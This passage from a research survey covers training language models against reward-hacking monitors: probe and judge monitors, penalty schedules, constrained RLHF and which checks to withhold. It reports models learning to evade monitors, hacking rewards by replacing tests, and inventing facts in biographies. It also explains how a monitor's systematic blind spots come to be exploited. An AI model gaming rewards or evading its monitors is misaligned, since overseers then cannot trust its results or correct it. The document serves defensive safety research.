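The researchers then subtracted 3.0 from the reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe that read the model's activations, and another was a larger language model used as a judge. On a set of examples collected before these runs, the probe classified about 76% correctly and the judge 86%. In most runs the model still hacked the reward, and the final models solved about as many problems as the untrained model. Models can learn to evade a monitor when its verdicts affect their reward.

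For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the answers' true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real ones with the same or higher initial accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at letting the model improve.

The difference lies in the pattern of the errors. If errors are random, every kind of hack has the same chance of getting caught. Under a 90% accurate monitor, a successful hack earns

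3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt by a model that solves 35% of its problems earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest work pays better, and no variation on the hack can change that.

A real monitor tends to keep making the same mistakes. Suppose it always catches nine kinds of hack and always misses a tenth, and all ten are equally common at first. This monitor also starts with 90% sensitivity, but the tenth kind earns the full 3.5 every time. Training makes that kind more common, and the monitor's sensitivity falls towards zero. Accuracy measured before training applies to the mix of hacks at that point, and training changes the mix.

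A comparison of judges supports this explanation. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 classified the early examples about equally well, with 85.7% and 85.2% correct. But the model solved only 12.7% of test problems after training against Qwen3 235B, compared with 19.4% after training against GLM 5.1. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues tested only four judges.

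### Why easier problems helped

The calculation above can be generalised. If the model solves a share *s* of its problems honestly and the monitor has accuracy *a*, honest work and hacking pay equally when

3.5 − 3a = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a), which gives a = 1 − s/2.

If a model solves 20% of its problems, its monitor must be more than 90% accurate for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. If the model solves 49%, an accuracy of 75.5% is enough. Wong and colleagues compared three problem sets, and the starting success rates were 20% on the hardest and 49% on the easiest.

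Easier problems can help even without a monitor. In a group of 16 rollouts with one hack and three honest solutions, each of the four gets an advantage of +1.73. With one hack and seven honest solutions, each of the eight gets +1.00, so training reinforces the hack less, and most of the reinforcement goes to honest solutions.

In the experiments, models hacked in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the hardest. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest, and the final models solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking.

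This is compatible with the SimHack experiments, in which starting with easy prompts made hacking start earlier. Those experiments reordered a fixed set of prompts, so the hard ones came together later, whereas Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones throughout. A developer can't always do that, because the hard problems may be the ones the model needs to learn to solve.

### How strongly to act on a monitor

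Weak penalties did not stop the hacking. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed it better but increased the incentive for the model to learn to evade the monitor. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed, producing almost no correct solutions.

Developers can also drop flagged rollouts from training. Dropping those flagged by the probe prevented the most worrying form of evasion, though some runs still hacked, while dropping those flagged by the judge did not help. This method can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every true hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack, because the model kept learning from failed attempts at the hack and from correct solutions that also replaced the test.

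A hypothetical group of eight rollouts shows why the choice matters. Two solve the task, five fail and one hacks. An honest success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Treatment of the hack | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave its reward at 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Drop it from training | +1.58 | −0.63 | none |
| Set its reward to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
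| Set its reward to −1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |

Dropping a hack from training stops reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. Setting its reward to zero makes hacking no better than failing honestly. A negative reward makes hacking worse than failing honestly, but an honest solution flagged by mistake is then punished just as severely.

Wong and colleagues applied their findings to the other two environments by flagging more answers, adding easier problems, and using either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped flagged answers. In the medical environment, this cut the hacking rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a run without the flaw. In the biography environment, the judge cut it by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9.

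The combined score also hid a drop in correctness in the biographies. Without a monitor, correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11 while the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96. The equally weighted total, which the experimenters used as their performance measure, rose from 0.96 to 1.46. With the better judge, correctness reached 0.32 but the total was only 1.25, so a team that ranked models by the total would have chosen the unmonitored model, which invented facts.

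The experiments used one small model and loopholes that software or other models could label, so the results may not hold for frontier models. No intervention removed the hacking entirely without reducing performance.

### Observation only

A team can keep a guardrail out of the reward and use it only to stop a run, reject a checkpoint or decide which rollouts to read. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an argument for this. Suppose 10% of a developer's training recipes produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

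Now suppose the developer trains every model to pass the test, and a misaligned model can learn to pass with only a small change. Almost all the models will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

Rejecting models is expensive, however. Only 18% pass in the first case, so the developer would need to train 5.6 models on average to get one that does. The argument also assumes that training on the test never makes a model better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, sets out the trade-off with Bayes' rule:

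odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%. If training on the test made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the odds would be 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the developer would do better by training on it. According to the reply, a developer should also learn from rejected models which recipes are poor, instead of drawing another recipe at random.

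The case for observing a check rather than training on it is strongest when the check is valuable and easy to corrupt. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers have found reward hacking by reading models' written reasoning. Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes a summary of OpenAI's 2025 advice to avoid strong optimisation pressure on that reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

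### A penalty in the reward

If developers only monitor reward hacking, the model still gets rewarded for it. For example, if a coding agent has found a leaked answer, the algorithm will keep reinforcing its use and the hack rate will rise. Xiaomi avoided this by setting the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.

A penalty suits a check that makes few errors, especially if the model can't exploit a pattern in them. For example, comparing a protected test file's contents before and after a rollout can establish whether the agent changed it. A judge's opinion on whether an explanation is honest is much less certain. Even for the file check, making the test read-only is usually better than penalising changes, because the agent then can't benefit from trying to change it.

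*When should we train against a scheming monitor* weighs the chance that a penalty teaches the model to behave better in general against the chance that it selects for misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. The Wong experiments suggest that both can happen in the same run, and the hack rate measured by the monitor doesn't show which effect is stronger.

### A constraint with an adjustable weight

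A fixed penalty always carries the same weight, even when the model is well within its limit. A constraint is closer to a guardrail in an A/B test, because it sets a limit and gives no extra credit for going beyond it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, formulate the problem as

maximise v₀, subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for each constraint i.

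Here v₀ is the average main reward, vᵢ is the average of another measure and θᵢ is its required minimum. They combine these into one expression,

L = v₀ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where μᵢ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the model to raise L and changes the weights to lower it. In its basic form, with a step size η, the update to each weight is

μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)).

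The weight grows while the model falls short of the limit and shrinks when it does better than required.

For a hack rate h, which should stay below a limit, the signs are reversed. The developer subtracts λ from the reward of each flagged rollout and adds η(h − limit) to λ at each step. With a limit of 1%, η = 10 and a hack rate of 5%, λ grows by 0.4 per step and rises from zero to 2.0 in five steps. If the hack rate then drops to 0.5%, λ shrinks by 0.05 per step and takes 40 steps to return to zero.

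Moskovitz and colleagues tested constraints on GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. Two automatic scores compared its replies with real ones. As each score increased, a held-out measure computed from other statistics of the text rose and then fell, as in other studies of over-optimisation. The researchers set θ for each score near the point where the held-out measure peaked.

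The best method held both scores at these targets while keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point. It beat ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training continued three times longer. Moving the targets 10% up or down gave worse results. A version that maximised the two scores subject to upper limits sounds more like a conventional guardrail, but it did worse, probably because its training was less stable.

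The method's inventors acknowledge two weaknesses. Finding the targets requires some access to the true measure, such as occasional human ratings. Also, the mathematical guarantee is at most that the average of all the models produced during training converges, but a developer releases a single model.

Later papers address the practical problems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a learned reward model and reports that the function used to keep the weights between −1 and 1 made them react too slowly, so it clips them to that range instead. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF, a related method that maximises helpfulness subject to a safety limit, as more complex and unstable than standard RLHF. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective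 Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the instability with a method whose final model provably converges.

None of this makes the measurement harder to fool. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, even an honest model will have about 5% of its rollouts flagged. With a 1% limit on flags, λ would keep growing and penalize honest work more and more. If the model instead learns to evade the monitor and sensitivity drops from 80% to 20%, a true hack rate of 4% will produce only 0.8% flagged hacks, and λ will shrink even though the hacking continues. A constraint on a monitor therefore needs people to read rollouts regularly so that the flagged rate can be corrected.

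### Training on some checks and withholding others

A developer with several checks can train the model on some and hold out the others. The division below, for a coding agent, is an inference from this evidence.

| Check | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects changes to protected files | Zero reward | It makes few mistakes |
| Judge that looks for known hacks | Moderate penalty, with human audits | It limits common hacks, but the model may learn to evade it |
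| Hidden tests by a different author | Withhold | They measure whether the repair works |
| Judge from another model family that runs its own tests | Withhold | It has different evidence from the training judge |
| Expert review of random rollouts | Withhold | It can find problems that no software looks for |

Withheld checks must work differently from the checks used in training. A second language model that reads the same text with the same instructions is a poor choice. In three of the programming runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate.

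A team also has to make sure that a withheld signal stays out of the reward. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown some graders its models' written reasoning during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's investigation, which found no easily measurable effect on the rewards and found that the score for how well the reasoning supported monitoring stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage. Logging what each grader receives would help a team find such a leak sooner.

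When a withheld check raises an alarm, adding that check to the reward may stop the alarm without fixing the problem. The team should first go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the environment or the scorer. If it does train on the check, it will need a new one to withhold.

Updating the training checks has its own trap. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks that require two things, such as putting a mathematical answer in the right format and getting it right. Suppose a team tests its format checker by how well it separates overall successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the checker scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. For a perfect format checker,

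AUC = 1 − q/2,

where q is the share of failures that have the right format.

In one experiment, training more than doubled the model's success rate. The model also almost stopped making format errors, so nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. That change would lower even a perfect checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

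Retraining the checker on these fresh outputs could make it worse, because the outputs would contain few format errors to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński found this kind of damage in experiments with heart recordings, and keeping old failures in the data prevented it. RL teams should likewise test a hack detector on saved hacks from earlier runs as well as on the current model's output, especially when the current model no longer seems to produce hacks.

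### Whether real users are harder to fool

Cursor trains its Composer coding model on the behaviour of real users and argues that these users are a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues write that a model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and will notice when the model hasn't done it, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Training on real users also avoids the errors that come from simulating people, who are much harder to simulate than computers.

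In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, latency fell by 10.3%, alongside the improvements in surviving edits and dissatisfied messages mentioned earlier. These results are encouraging, but Cursor gives no confidence intervals or numbers of users, so readers can't judge how precise they are. The edit and message measures also resemble the user responses that Cursor turns into rewards. If they were part of the reward, the A/B test and training relied on the same signal, as they did at OpenAI. This objection applies less to latency, but lower latency doesn't necessarily make the agent better.

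Jackson and colleagues say their argument holds if the reward truly captures what users want. GPT-4o's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users, but they captured what people liked at the moment of reading. Composer's reward is better grounded, because code that someone keeps has usually passed some test beyond a first impression. But an edit can survive for an hour with an unnoticed security flaw. Cursor caught the fall in Composer's editing rate through its own monitoring, not user complaints.

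The GPT-4o case also offers some support for Cursor's view. Within days of the full release, user reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring exposed a problem that the automatic tests and the small A/B test had missed. Fooling real users was harder than scoring well on the metrics OpenAI had built from their clicks, but users found the problem only after the model had reached them. Cursor could learn more from its users by keeping some of their later behaviour out of the reward and using it only to judge the checkpoints. For example, it could measure whether users undo or repair an edit a month afterwards.
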